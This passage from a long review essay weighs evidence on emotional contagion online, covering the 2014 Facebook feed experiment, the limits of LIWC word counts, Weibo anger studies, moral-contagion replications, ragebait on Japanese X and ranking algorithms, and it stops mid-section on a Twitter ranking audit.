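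The researchers accept that homophily alone could produce their result. They reasonably argue that homophily and contagion probably both occur in the real world, but their data do not show how much of the 4.34 points comes from each. Comparing each timeline with the same user's usual timeline would remove stable differences between users, but not the effect of shared events, such as a goal that thousands of supporters see within a minute of each other.

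Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026), in *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, studied a platform whose users label each post with their current emotion, which avoids the errors software can make when inferring emotion from words. Their main analysis covered about a million posts by 29,454 users, along with what the accounts they followed had posted in the three hours before each post. For all seven kinds of emotion in the analysis, including sadness, anger and fear, users saw more than the usual share of an emotion before posting it themselves.

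That is evidence against the idea that users only borrow each other's vocabulary, although they could borrow labels as well. But Takahashi and Tsugawa used the same kind of pooled baseline, and they acknowledge that homophily and outside events could explain the pattern. Their measure of susceptibility has the same weakness. It counts how often a user's post matches the emotion that has risen furthest above the baseline in the timeline, so someone who is usually sad and follows mostly sad people would score as highly susceptible without ever reacting to a post. They found that highly susceptible users followed each other about eight times as often as chance would predict, but groups of similar people would produce the same pattern.

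A few recent studies have tried to measure the causal effect of what users see. In *Emotional Peer Effects in Online Eating Disordered Community* (2025), Ianni, Mentzakis and colleagues compared just over 3,000 Twitter users who said they had an eating disorder with a random sample of other users. Their instrument was the position and characteristics of more distant people in the network, such as friends of friends, which they assumed affect a user only through the user's friends. The general users conformed strongly to the average level of negative emotion among the accounts they followed, and users with eating disorders conformed less. This instrument is less credible than rainfall because people help to choose their network. If similar people cluster, friends of friends will resemble the user even without any influence.

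*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on toxic content. Cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduced engagement with them by only 0.16%, so users' existing habits and preferences mattered far more than what they had just seen. Engaging with toxic posts is different from writing negative ones, but if emotional posts behave similarly, most of the resemblance between a user's posts and timeline would exist without contagion.

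### Anger on Weibo

The rain and Twitter studies treated all negative emotion alike. Fan, Xu and Zhao (2018), in *Higher contagion and weaker ties mean anger spreads faster than joy*, sorted nearly 12 million posts by 92,176 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, into joy, anger, disgust and sadness. The posts covered about six months from September 2014. In the hour before users wrote an angry post, the share of angry posts they received was 2.1 percentage points higher than usual. The increase was smaller for joy and trivial for disgust and sadness.

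Angry reposts were also more likely than joyful ones to pass on messages from people with whom the user shared few friends and had little history of reposting. Such weak ties often connect separate communities, so an emotion that spreads through them can reach more of the network. The researchers also examined bursts of discussion around news events, 37 dominated by anger and 200 by joy. The angry bursts peaked sooner, after the equivalent of roughly 56 hours compared with 71 for the joyful ones.

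As on Twitter, the baseline was an average over all users, so it did not control for homophily. Shared events are an even bigger problem for anger than for joy, because people often get angry about the news. Reposts show that a message passed from one user to another, but not that the anger did, since a person can repost an angry message without becoming angrier.

In *Weak ties strengthen anger contagion in social media* (2020), the same team, Fan, Xu and Zhao, kept the finding about weak ties but no longer argued that anger is more contagious than joy. They compared real reposts with a simulation in which a setting above zero makes an emotion favour strong ties and one below zero makes it favour weak ties. When tie strength was measured by shared friends, the best match was 0.4 for joy and 0.1 for anger. Both emotions therefore spread more readily between people with close ties, though the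 preference was weaker for anger.

### Does negative emotion spread more than positive?

Most of these studies don't find that negative emotion is more contagious than positive emotion, even though people generally respond more strongly to bad events than to good ones.

| Evidence | Negative | Positive | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and Christakis, friendships | Each unhappy contact lowers the chance of happiness by 7% | Each happy contact raises it by 9% | Positive, slightly |
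| Coviello and colleagues, rain | 1.29 extra posts among friends | 1.75 extra posts among friends | Positive |
| 2014 Facebook experiment | 0.07 points fewer negative words when Facebook cut negative posts | 0.1 points fewer positive words when it cut positive posts | No clear difference |
| Ferrara and Yang, Twitter | 4.34 points above baseline | 4.50 points above baseline | Depends on the scale |
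| Fan and colleagues, Weibo | Anger 2.1 points above baseline, sadness and disgust trivial | Joy above baseline, but less than anger | Anger |
| Takahashi and Tsugawa, Vent | Sadness, anger and fear each less than 1.29 times baseline | "Positivity" (labels such as "hopeful") 1.61 times baseline | Positive |

The rain study has the clearest difference (P = 0.001), but its estimates depend on the assumption that rain affects distant friends only through emotional posts. In the Framingham study, only the number of happy contacts had a reliable effect in every version of the analysis. But Fowler and Christakis defined "unhappy" in a way that meant they were comparing very happy contacts with everyone else.

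In the Twitter study, the excess of positive tweets is larger in percentage points, but the excess of negative tweets is larger relative to the baseline, because positive tweets were twice as common to begin with. Users' timelines contained 25% more negative tweets than expected before they posted a negative tweet, but only 13% more positive tweets than expected before they posted a positive one. Ferrara and Yang nevertheless concluded that positive emotion is more contagious, partly because even the least susceptible users were 1.6 times as likely to "adopt" positive emotion as negative. That ratio is not evidence of greater contagion if positive tweets are twice as common.

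Proportions can also mislead. On Vent, positivity had the highest ratio of the seven emotions, but it was also the rarest, at 5% of posts, compared with 27% for sadness. A rise of three percentage points would increase a 5% share by 60% but a 27% share by only 11%. The 2014 experiment is similarly ambiguous, because Facebook removed about twice as many positive posts as negative ones, and the effects were about the same size.

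Different negative emotions may spread differently. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reviews earlier research on how emotional posts spread, most of it about sharing. Positive news tended to spread more, but in politics negative emotion increased sharing more reliably. According to the review, arousal, meaning how strongly an emotion stirs people up, explained these differences better than whether the emotion was positive or negative. Anger, anxiety and awe encouraged sharing, while sadness discouraged it.

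The Weibo results fit that account, with anger well above the baseline and sadness barely above it. LIWC's list of negative words mixes the two, so the rain study and the 2014 experiment may each have averaged an emotion that spreads with one that hardly does. On Vent, however, sadness was also more common than usual in users' timelines before they posted something sad. People use Vent to share their feelings, and they may respond to sad posts differently from people scrolling through Weibo.

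## The case that the studies measured words rather than feelings

Most studies of contagion online, including the 2014 experiment, score posts with software and treat the scores as evidence of emotion. Sceptics object that people can change their wording without feeling any different. Set out in steps, their case against the Facebook experiment is:

1. Emotional contagion is a change in what a person feels.
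2. The experiment measured only the emotional words in people's posts.
3. Counts of emotional words do not track what people feel.
4. The experiment therefore did not show emotional contagion.

Even if every step of this argument holds, users' feelings may have changed, but the experiment would not be evidence of it. Nobody disputes that the researchers only counted words. John Grohol, founder of the psychology website Psych Central, complained to BuzzFeed News that they had never given users a mood questionnaire. The definition of contagion and the value of word counts are more open to argument.

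### Whether contagion has to involve feelings

In one passage, Kramer and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of whether seeing emotional expressions leads people to write similar ones, which they call "a form of emotional contagion". Under that definition the experiment clearly succeeded and the sceptics' argument fails, but the definition would also cover someone who repeats a friend's phrase without feeling anything.

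The paper also claims that contagion leads people to "experience the same emotions without their awareness". This larger claim is about feelings, and the narrow definition cannot support it.

### Whether emotional words track feelings

Kramer and colleagues justified their measure by saying that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being. In his doctoral dissertation, *Emotion in Social Media* (2017), Panger examined the three studies of emotional expression they cited and found little support for this claim. One, on daily mood rhythms on Twitter, did not check LIWC against what people felt. Another, an earlier Facebook paper by Kramer, relied on a preliminary analysis in which LIWC scores correlated at only 0.17 with life satisfaction, even with more than 200 posts per person. In the third, on group chat, LIWC could not distinguish groups expressing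 negative emotion from neutral ones.

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into ...*, tested whether the emotional words in people's Facebook posts reflect how they feel. In four experience-sampling studies, they compared the emotional words young adults posted with the feelings those same people reported at several moments during the day. Neither predicted the other.

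A relationship too weak to show up in such studies might still be useful in a sample as large as Facebook's, so Kross and colleagues simulated what would happen with more and more observations. Significant relationships did appear, but in three of the six models they were in the wrong direction, as they would be if people used more positive words when they felt worse, and that is no better than chance. With enough data almost any correlation becomes significant, so the tiny P values in the 2014 experiment are not evidence that its word counts measured feelings.

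Posts do contain information about feelings, though. When human judges rated how emotional the same Facebook posts were, their ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt. The weak point is therefore word counting. Facebook could not easily have used human judges, because its researchers had designed the experiment so that nobody read users' posts.

Panger's data show where information about users' feelings gets lost. He had 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users report how they felt roughly three times a day for a week. They also rated the emotions in their own recent posts, and Panger scored the same posts with LIWC.

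| Correlation between | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings of their posts and their daily feelings | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| LIWC scores and users' ratings, one post at a time | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| LIWC scores and users' ratings, each person's posts combined | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| LIWC scores and users' daily feelings | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Posts reflect feelings imperfectly, and LIWC scores reflect posts imperfectly. If the errors at the two stages are unrelated, the correlation between LIWC scores and feelings should be roughly the product of the correlations at each stage, or 0.12 for Facebook (0.44 × 0.27). Panger found a correlation of 0.09, which is close to that but also compatible with no relationship, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.19. At best, LIWC scores account for a few per cent of the differences in how people feel.

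The top row of the table may overstate how well posts reflect feelings, because the same person supplied both ratings and may have remembered the mood behind each post. The judges in the Kross studies had no such memory, so their success is more convincing.

Posts reveal some feelings better than others. After adjusting for differences in how people use rating scales, Panger found a correlation of 0.62 between loneliness in Facebook posts and loneliness in daily life, but only 0.16 for anger. On Twitter, the correlation for anger was 0.18. Anger seemed to spread most readily on Weibo, yet it is one of the emotions that posts reveal least well. Facebook posts were also a poorer guide to negative feelings among users who worried more about how they came across.

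Similar results come from ordinary speech, which suggests that the way people present themselves online is not the only cause. For *The Language of Well-Being*, 185 people wore a device that recorded snatches of their conversation, and reported their emotions four times a day. According to The Psychologist, the researchers compared 1,579 LIWC measurements with the reports from the same three-hour periods and found no association between the number of emotional words and the speakers' moods. People use emotional words for many purposes besides describing their current state, such as telling stories about last week or saying they "love" a sandwich or "hate" a football club.

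There is strong evidence that a user's LIWC word-count score for a week is nearly useless as a guide to how that user felt.

### The trouble with short posts

In a Psych Central article, which Catholic Counselors' *Was Facebook Manipulating Us* reproduces at length, Grohol objected more specifically that LIWC's makers designed it for texts of at least 400 words, such as essays and therapy transcripts. In a text that long, a few misclassified words hardly affect the score. A status update may have only one emotional word, and if the program misclassifies it, the whole score is wrong.

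The program scores "I am not happy" as 25% positive and 0% negative, because "happy" is on its positive list and "not" is on neither list. Grohol, who gave this example, thought "not" would count as negative and the message would come out as mixed, so the error is worse than he supposed.

Panger's data support his point about length. The median Facebook post had eight words, of which LIWC classed one as emotional. Even after Panger combined each person's posts, the median was 52 words, four of them emotional.

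But the objection affects the two halves of the 2014 experiment differently. The outcome scores rested on about 200 words per person, which is short by Grohol's standard but much longer than a single post. When choosing which posts to leave out of the feed, a single word was enough for the software to classify a post, so it would have removed "I am not happy" as a positive one. Such mistakes made the experimental feeds less different from the control feeds than the researchers intended, which would tend to weaken the effect they were looking for and could not easily have created it.

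### What random assignment proves

Facebook assigned users to groups at random, so sarcasm, negation and slang should have been about equally common in both groups' posts. Misreading them adds noise and may shift both groups' scores up or down, but it leaves the difference between the groups roughly intact. The experiment therefore still shows that something about the altered feeds caused people to use different words.

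Anyone who denies that this was contagion therefore has to explain how the feed could change people's words without changing their feelings. Besides mimicry, Panger proposes conformity, in which people feel some pressure to match the prevailing tone. A user whose feed is full of complaints may complain about the weather because other people seem to be complaining. Panger points out that these posts would look the same as posts by someone who had caught a bad mood.

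A small experiment shows that people's wording can change without a measured change in mood. In *Linguistic Affect*, students read a narrative written from either a positive or a negative perspective. Those who read the positive version then used more positive words (P = 0.005), and those who read the negative version used more negative words (P = 0.002). The two groups' scores on a standard mood questionnaire did not differ. The questionnaire may have missed a small change in mood, so the experiment is better evidence that people copy wording than that their feelings did not change.

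Users may also have copied text outright. Van Ryn (2014), in *Facebook emotions can be 'viral' but aren't very contagious, study finds*, suggested that pasted text could account for an effect this small. Facebook users pass on jokes, appeals and sentimental messages, and Panger notes that the site probably already had a button for resharing posts in January 2012. If the experiment kept users from seeing a message, they could not pass it on. Kramer and colleagues do not mention excluding copied text from their word counts.

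When Facebook showed users fewer positive posts, they wrote on average about a fifth of a positive word less than their controls, even after accounting for their writing less overall. If one person in 50 missed the chance to paste in a message with ten positive words, that alone would produce a drop of this size. Van Ryn also mentions sarcastic and insincere remarks, but these are a less plausible explanation because the altered feeds would have had to change how often people made them.

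Tact is another possible explanation. Yarkoni imagines logging on to announce an "awesome day" at the beach and finding that an acquaintance's father has just died. He might drop the post because celebrating would seem inappropriate, without feeling any sadder himself. If people saw fewer such deaths in their feeds, they would abandon fewer happy posts, which would explain why they used more positive words when Facebook cut negative posts. Conformity better explains why they also wrote fewer negative words, since tact would hardly make someone complain more after reading about a death.

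The experiment provides no direct evidence for any of these explanations. They matter because the experiment cannot distinguish them from contagion, and each requires only a small number of users to behave in ordinary ways.

### How cutting one emotion adds to the other

Kramer and colleagues argued that mimicry did not explain their cross-valence results, because having fewer negative words to copy would not lead people to write more positive ones.

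Panger's reply is that the researchers had changed the supply of both kinds of words. Cutting positive posts makes the feed shorter, so the negative posts that remain are a larger share of it. If the software omits a fraction x of positive posts, and no post counts as both positive and negative, then

negative share = 0.224 ÷ (1 − 0.468x)

because 22.4% of posts were negative and 46.8% were positive. With half the positive posts gone, x is 0.5, and the negative share rises from 22.4% to 29.2%. Control users lost just as many posts, but at random, so about 22.4% of their feed was still negative.

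When both feeds shrink from 1,000 posts to 766, a user who lost only positive posts still has all 224 negative ones, while a control user has about 172. Users who lost only positive posts therefore saw more negative posts than the controls, as well as fewer positive ones, and had more negative words to copy. The extra negative words they wrote could be a response simply to seeing more of them.

If so, all four of the experiment's results should show users' words changing in proportion to the mix of posts they saw. The next table tests this for a user who lost half of the targeted posts.

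| Posts cut | Emotion measured | Change in share of feed (points) | Change in users' words (points) | Change in words per 10 points of feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −16.3 | −0.1 | 0.06 |
| Positive | Negative | +6.8 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
| Negative | Negative | −9.8 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Negative | Positive | +5.9 | +0.06 | 0.10 |

The rates in the last column are similar, and the one that stands out comes from the least certain of the four estimates. At an omission rate of 60%, the rates are 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08. The cross-valence results are about as large as one would expect if people simply responded to what they saw, so explaining them doesn't require a special effect of one emotion on the other. Either contagion or copying would produce this pattern, so the researchers' main argument against mimicry fails if the feed changed in the way Panger describes.

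Whether it did depends on how many posts contained both kinds of words. A post such as "love the band, hate the venue" could disappear when the software cut either emotion. In June 2015 Kramer confirmed to Panger by email that posts could count as both, but he did not know what percentage did. If b is the share of all posts with both kinds of words, the formula becomes

negative share = (0.224 − bx) ÷ (1 − 0.468x)

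When the software cuts positive posts, the share of negative posts rises only if fewer than about 10.5% of all posts contain both positive and negative words. That is the overlap expected if positive words were just as common in negative posts as in the rest (0.224 × 0.468). If the overlap were 15%, removing half the positive posts would lower the negative share from 22.4% to 19.5%. The same threshold applies to the positive share when the software cuts negative posts.

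It isn't clear which side of the threshold Facebook's posts fell on. People often stick to one tone in a short post, which keeps b low, but a long post is more likely to include words from both lists. Panger's reason for assuming that the shares rose is that users wrote more of the opposite emotion. This is circular, because he uses the result he wants to explain as evidence for his explanation. Facebook could have settled this by counting the posts that contained both kinds of words.

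The design could also have avoided the problem by replacing each missing positive post with a neutral one. The share of negative posts would then have stayed at 22.4%, except for any change caused by removing posts that counted as both positive and negative.

Panger's arithmetic also weakens the researchers' case against social comparison, which relied on users writing more negatively when they saw fewer happy posts. Those users may have felt less envy while also responding to a gloomier feed. The net result shows only that the gloomier feed had a stronger effect on their words. Posts may also reveal little envy, because few people want to tell their friends about it.

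### How people feel while they browse

Panger's survey offers a different test. If the emotions in posts pass to readers with any strength, people should feel more of the emotions common in posts while they are reading them. Facebook posts expressed more amusement, awe and pride than people felt in daily life, and less tiredness and sleepiness. But while browsing Facebook, people were no more amused or awed than at other times, slightly less proud, and more tired and sleepy.

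Across the survey's 36 emotions, those unusually common in Facebook posts tended to be unusually rare among people browsing the site (a correlation of −0.41). On Twitter the correlation was weaker but also negative (−0.13). Anger was more common in posts on both platforms than in daily life, yet people were not significantly angrier while browsing. The exception was disgust on Twitter, which was higher both in tweets and among people reading them.

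Panger told Maclay (2018), writing for the University of California, that the idea of contagion is either wrong or contagion is "just not potent enough" to overcome the situations in which people browse. His data don't show which. People open Facebook in bed or while waiting for a train, so they may well have been sleepy or bored before they saw any posts. A friend's anger could make a tired reader a little angrier and still leave that reader calmer than at work. Panger also had no record of the posts people read, so he used the posts they wrote instead. His results are evidence against strong contagion, but he could easily have missed a weak effect. Changing people's feeds and then asking how they feel is a better test.

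### Why averages can work when individual scores fail

Defenders of word counts also point out that the 2014 experiment compared averages for groups of about 155,000 people rather than trying to judge any one person's mood. An average can be accurate even when the individual scores behind it are inaccurate.

But averaging does not remove errors that all lean the same way, just as combining one person's posts does not. Hedonometer.org, a site that estimates the mood of Twitter from about 50 million tweets a day, recorded a low point on 24 May 2010, around the final episode of the TV series *Lost*. Its word list rates "lost" as negative, so a larger sample would not have corrected the error.

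The best evidence that the tone of posts tracks average mood comes from Austria. In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) analysed 268,128 answers to a mood survey on the website of the newspaper Der Standard, collected over 20 days in November 2020. They compared the daily percentage of positive answers with the emotional tone of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's forum, combining scores from the German version of LIWC and a machine-learning program. The correlation was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97).

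The researchers then repeated the comparison with more than half a million tweets by Austrian users, most of whom had probably not taken the survey. They had predicted a positive correlation and found one of 0.63. It rose to 0.90 when they compared each day's survey with the next day's tweets, although they chose that delay after looking at the data.

Negative words tracked mood less well. The correlation between LIWC's negative score and positive mood should have been strongly negative, as it was on Twitter (−0.63), but on the newspaper's forum it was 0.03. Pellert and colleagues suspect that forum users complained and swore in Austrian dialect, which LIWC's word list does not cover. Whatever the reason, a measure of negative emotion that works on one platform may fail on another, even in the same country and month.

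These results and the findings of Kross and Panger can both be true. Suppose that each day's news shifts everyone's mood and everyone's posts by a tenth of the usual difference between individuals, and that nothing else connects a person's posts with their mood. The correlation between individuals' posts and moods would then be about 0.01. But averaging the roughly 22,600 forum posts and 13,400 survey answers collected each day would remove nearly all the individual variation and leave the effect of the news, so the correlation between the daily averages would be about 0.99.

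The Austrian study supports claims about populations, such as that a country was gloomier on Tuesday than on Monday. It provides very little evidence about whether a particular person who wrote a gloomy post on Tuesday felt gloomy, or caught the feeling from a friend.

The Facebook experiment compared large groups, so noise in individual scores was not a serious problem. But daily averages of word counts track mood because events such as a rise in COVID-19 cases change how people feel, and their words change as a result. Both of Facebook's groups lived through the same week of news, so that influence cancels out of the comparison. The groups still differed in the words they had been reading, which could have changed the words they wrote without changing how they felt. Even if word counts tracked national mood perfectly from day to day, that would not show that they can be used to distinguish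 this direct effect from a change in feeling.

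## The case that negative content spreads by being shared and promoted

A feed can fill with angry posts even if reading them makes no one angrier. Users choose which posts to share, and ranking algorithms determine which posts appear in feeds. If both favour negative posts, people will see more negative emotion than their friends write. Those who emphasise this selection claim that sharing and promotion explain most of the negativity people see online. They can still accept that readers sometimes take on the emotion in a post.

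### What a reshare shows

Suppose the woman who read her friends' posts about the rail strike reshares one of them instead of writing her own. The post may have made her angry. Or she may have been furious since her train failed to turn up that morning, and shared the post because it put her view well. She might also want to warn other commuters, or to get people to laugh at a friend she thinks is being ridiculous. In every case, the platform records only that she reshared the post and when she did.

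If software scores the reshared text as the woman's own writing, her page will also match her friend's perfectly, even though she only shared the post.

Sharing may not reflect much commitment. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of more than a million posts that linked to petitions on Change.org. Outrage helped the petitions spread but did not always lead people to sign them. This is a reason not to assume that a share reflects a strong reaction, although someone can be angry and still not sign.

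### How selection raises exposure

In a made-up example, users write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are angry. Each post reaches 100 followers, and each reshare reaches 100 more people. Users reshare the average angry post 1.5 times and the average other post once. The angry posts could then be seen 25,000 times and the others 180,000 times. Selective resharing alone therefore raises the share of angry posts from 10% of what users write to 12% of what they could see.

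If a ranking algorithm is also twice as likely to show an angry post as any other, the angry share of the feed rises to about 22%. The share has more than doubled, although nobody has caught an emotion or written any additional angry posts. Readers may also conclude that other people are angrier than those people really are.

If emotion is only as contagious as the 2014 Facebook experiment found, contagion would add very little to this. Assuming that adding negative posts has an equal and opposite effect to removing them, raising the angry share of the feed by 12 percentage points would lead people to write only about eight more negative words in every 10,000.

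Selecting negative posts to share and promote also multiplies any contagion. The total effect on readers is the number of exposures times the average effect of each one, so doubling the exposures doubles the total if the average stays the same. A platform could expose its users to much more anger even if each post barely affected them.

### The dispute over moral contagion

The best-known evidence that people prefer to share emotional posts concerns moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgement and an emotion. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted these words in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used the 159 words that appeared on both an existing list of moral words and an existing list of emotional words. "Hate" was on both lists, while "duty" was only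 on the moral list and "fear" only on the emotional one.

Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19% more retweets for tweets about gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change. These estimates control for the tweeter's number of followers and verified status, and for links and pictures in the tweet. Words that were emotional but not moral were associated with 15% more retweets for same-sex marriage and 8% more for climate change, but no difference for gun control.

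Brady and colleagues called this pattern moral contagion, but in their study "contagion" meant the number of retweets. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) likewise describe the theory as a claim that morally framed content is more viral. In both uses of the term, content can be contagious even if readers feel nothing.

Negative tweets were not consistently shared more either. In tweets about climate change, each negative moral-emotional word was associated with 31% more retweets, while positive ones had no clear effect. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. Most people tweeting about same-sex marriage at the time supported it, so users seem to have shared posts that fitted the prevailing mood. Of the emotions examined, only sadness was consistently related to sharing, and sadder tweets were retweeted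 less.

Moral-emotional tweets about gun control and climate change also spread more among people on the author's political side. Many of those people presumably agreed with the author already, which fits the idea that users pass on posts expressing what they already feel. The posts may also have made them angrier.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tested whether the result held in six other collections of tweets, and it did in only two. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing of tweets about COVID-19 and 28% more for the Mueller report, but 9% less for #MeToo. There was no clear effect for the 2016 US election, the Brexit result or the Women's March. Burton and colleagues could make the original study's adjustments only for COVID-19 and the Mueller report, and the COVID-19 effect disappeared when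 they did.

Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. In four of the six collections, tweets with more of these letters spread further. In five, the letter count alone predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words alone. They did not think the letters caused anything. Like the apparent spread of height among teenage friends, the result is a warning against treating a correlation as evidence of contagion.

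Tweet length is one possible explanation. Longer tweets contain more of every letter and have more room for something worth sharing. They also have more room for moral-emotional words, so length could inflate the original finding too. Brady and colleagues counted the other moral and emotional words separately, but that would remove only part of this problem.

Four of the six tests failed, but they weaken the original finding less than that count suggests, because only the #MeToo result clearly contradicts it. The Brexit and Women's March collections were small, and their results are compatible with a 13% increase per word. The election collection contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show what makes an ordinary tweet popular.

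Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) later repeated the study in a preregistered test on 849,266 messages, reported in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, and found a 15% increase per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. The published abstract gives an average increase of 13% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 20%), according to FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications. Another version of the abstract gives 12%.

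These results make it very unlikely that the average association arose by chance. The researchers also found it when they used a language model, GPT-3.5, to assess the messages, so it doesn't depend entirely on the word lists. But repeating the correlation does not answer Burton and colleagues' main objection, that a correlation cannot show what made people share. For example, shocking events might lead people both to use stronger language and to share more posts about them, and this could happen in all 27 studies.

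The effect also differs greatly between topics. In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, moral-emotional posts on Weibo spread widely when the issue was the conduct of individuals, but the effect was weaker, and sometimes reversed, when the issue was how institutions work. In debates about gender-based violence, posts expressing fear spread, but moral-emotional wording could reduce sharing.

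### What 13% more means for one post

The 13% increase applies to the expected number of shares. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get 113 with one more moral-emotional word and about 144 with three more (100 × 1.13³), if the words cause the increase.

Most posts get far fewer than 100 shares. In the 2017 study, at least 70% of the tweets on each topic had no retweets. Someone whose tweets average 0.5 retweets would average 0.565 by adding a moral-emotional word to each, a gain of one retweet for about every 15 tweets, which they would never notice. The same 13% increase would be worth having for a politician or news outlet whose posts get thousands of shares.

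The figure describes an increase in the average number of shares, so it doesn't mean that the chance of anyone sharing a post rises from, say, 30% to 43%. A few hugely popular posts can strongly affect that average. Burton and colleagues point out that one tweet may get 100,000 retweets when the median is zero.

### Resharing after celebrity suicides

Moral-emotional words mix several emotions. Nouri, Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Online propagation of emotions*, separated these emotions in tweets about four celebrities who died by suicide in 2012 and 2013. They examined 91,868 cascades, each a tweet and all its retweets in the three weeks after the death. Two-thirds of the cascades had only one retweet. A language model assigned each original tweet a dominant emotion.

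The table shows their estimates converted into percentage differences from neutral tweets. The last column covers only cascades with at least five retweets. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Dominant emotion | Share of cascades | Size | Lifetime | Time to fifth retweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 40.3% | −9% | −7% | +23% |
| Sadness | 33.1% | −8% | 0%* | +11%* |
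| Surprise | 5.0% | −4%* | −16% | −15%* |
| Anger | 4.4% | −6% | −14% | −20% |
| Joy | 4.0% | −8% | +21% | +36% |
| Disgust | 2.0% | +86%* | +24%* | −34% |

Angry tweets spread quickly but soon stopped, and their cascades were slightly smaller than those of neutral tweets. Fearful tweets spread more slowly and less widely. Fear or sadness was the dominant emotion in nearly three-quarters of the cascades, even though neither helped a tweet get shared. The most likely reason is that so many people expressed those emotions in reaction to the deaths. A shared event can therefore fill a conversation with negative emotion even when contagion and selective sharing contribute little.

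The evidence that disgust spreads more widely is uncertain, although Nouri and colleagues call it "the most contagious emotion". Disgusted tweets had significantly larger cascades only when the researchers left out cascades with a single retweet. The data included only about 1,800 disgust cascades, so a few very large ones could account for much of the estimate. The significance tests also grouped the data by celebrity, and four celebrities are too few for such tests to be reliable.

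The sorting of tweets by emotion is a bigger weakness. When the researchers checked 1,000 tweets against human judgements, the model's label matched the human one for only about 29% of them (a weighted recall of 0.29). That is better than guessing among seven categories, but many of the tweets in the "fear" row were probably not fearful. The analysis also left out tweets that nobody shared, so it cannot show whether anger makes a first retweet more likely.

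Nouri and colleagues use the word "contagious", but they distinguish resharing from emotional contagion and acknowledge that they did not test whether users felt the emotions they passed on.

### Ragebait on Japanese X

Some people write posts to make readers angry, because angry readers respond. Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, studied this ragebait in Japanese posts on X (formerly Twitter) from October 2022 to June 2023. They used the language model GPT-5.4 mini to label whether posts seemed intended to provoke and likely to cause anger, disgust or strong discomfort, then trained smaller models on those labels to classify millions of posts.

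Ragebait was rare. GPT-5.4 mini found it in 822 (4.11%) of 20,000 posts chosen at random from those with more than 50 likes, reposts, replies or quotes. The smaller models flagged 6.42% of 17.4 million posts that users had reposted, and 2.45% of 34.5 million that had received a reply or a quote.

Even these figures may be too high. In tests, the smaller models detected 86% of ragebait. If 4.11% of the reposted posts were really ragebait, the models would have correctly flagged about 3.5% of reposted posts, and the other 2.9 points of the 6.42% they flagged would be mistakes. People also disagree about what counts as ragebait. Two human judges gave the same answer for 78.5% of a sample of posts, and each agreed with GPT-5.4 mini about 75% of the time.

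Ragebait gained reposts only slightly faster than other posts and likes at almost the same rate, but it gained replies and quotes clearly faster. Among replies to ragebait, 52% were negative, compared with 21% of replies to other posts. Anger appeared in 26.58% of replies to ragebait and 4.27% of replies to other posts. For quotes, where users add a comment to someone else's post, the figures were 35.53% and 6.40%.

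Because ragebait is so rare, it still accounts for a small part of the anger in replies. Posts that the models classed as ragebait received 2.4% of all replies in the data and about 13% of the angry ones.

Angry replies to ragebait are not good evidence of contagion, in which readers would come to share the poster's anger. Readers who reply angrily to ragebait are angry at the poster, who may be calm. One of the study's examples is a dry remark that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing.

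Part of the contrast also comes from the method. The definition of ragebait includes being likely to make readers angry, so a model that applies it well will pick out posts with angry replies. Four contentious topics, including party politics and vaccines, made up 52% of ragebait content but 15% of other posts. People may argue more about such topics even when no one is trying to provoke them. Comparing ragebait with other posts on the same topic would show how much the provocation adds.

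### Why platforms might promote emotional posts

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten types of engagement with each tweet, including retweets, replies and spending at least two minutes on it. If the algorithm treats angry replies much like friendly ones, it will tend to promote ragebait.

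The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross argue that emotional contagion online differs from the face-to-face kind because a platform decides which expressions each person sees. The platform also has a motive to raise users' emotions, since emotional posts hold people's attention and platforms make money from attention. An algorithm that learns to maximise engagement will therefore tend to select emotional posts, even if nobody at the company wants users to be upset.

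The 2014 experiment supports the first step of this argument, since people wrote less when Facebook removed emotional posts from their feeds. But the drop was much larger when the removed posts were positive than when they were negative. On that evidence, a platform would profit at least as much from promoting cheerful posts as from promoting angry ones.

The motive that Goldenberg and Gross describe may be real, but platforms don't have to promote anger to protect their income. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge (2026)*, researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They compared five alternative ranking algorithms with the usual feeds and concluded that content meant to bridge political divides can improve some social outcomes without necessarily reducing engagement.

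### Whether ranking makes feeds angrier

Milli and colleagues directly tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured anger, in an audit published in its final version in 2025. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown them. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, on measures including how angry, sad or anxious each author seemed.

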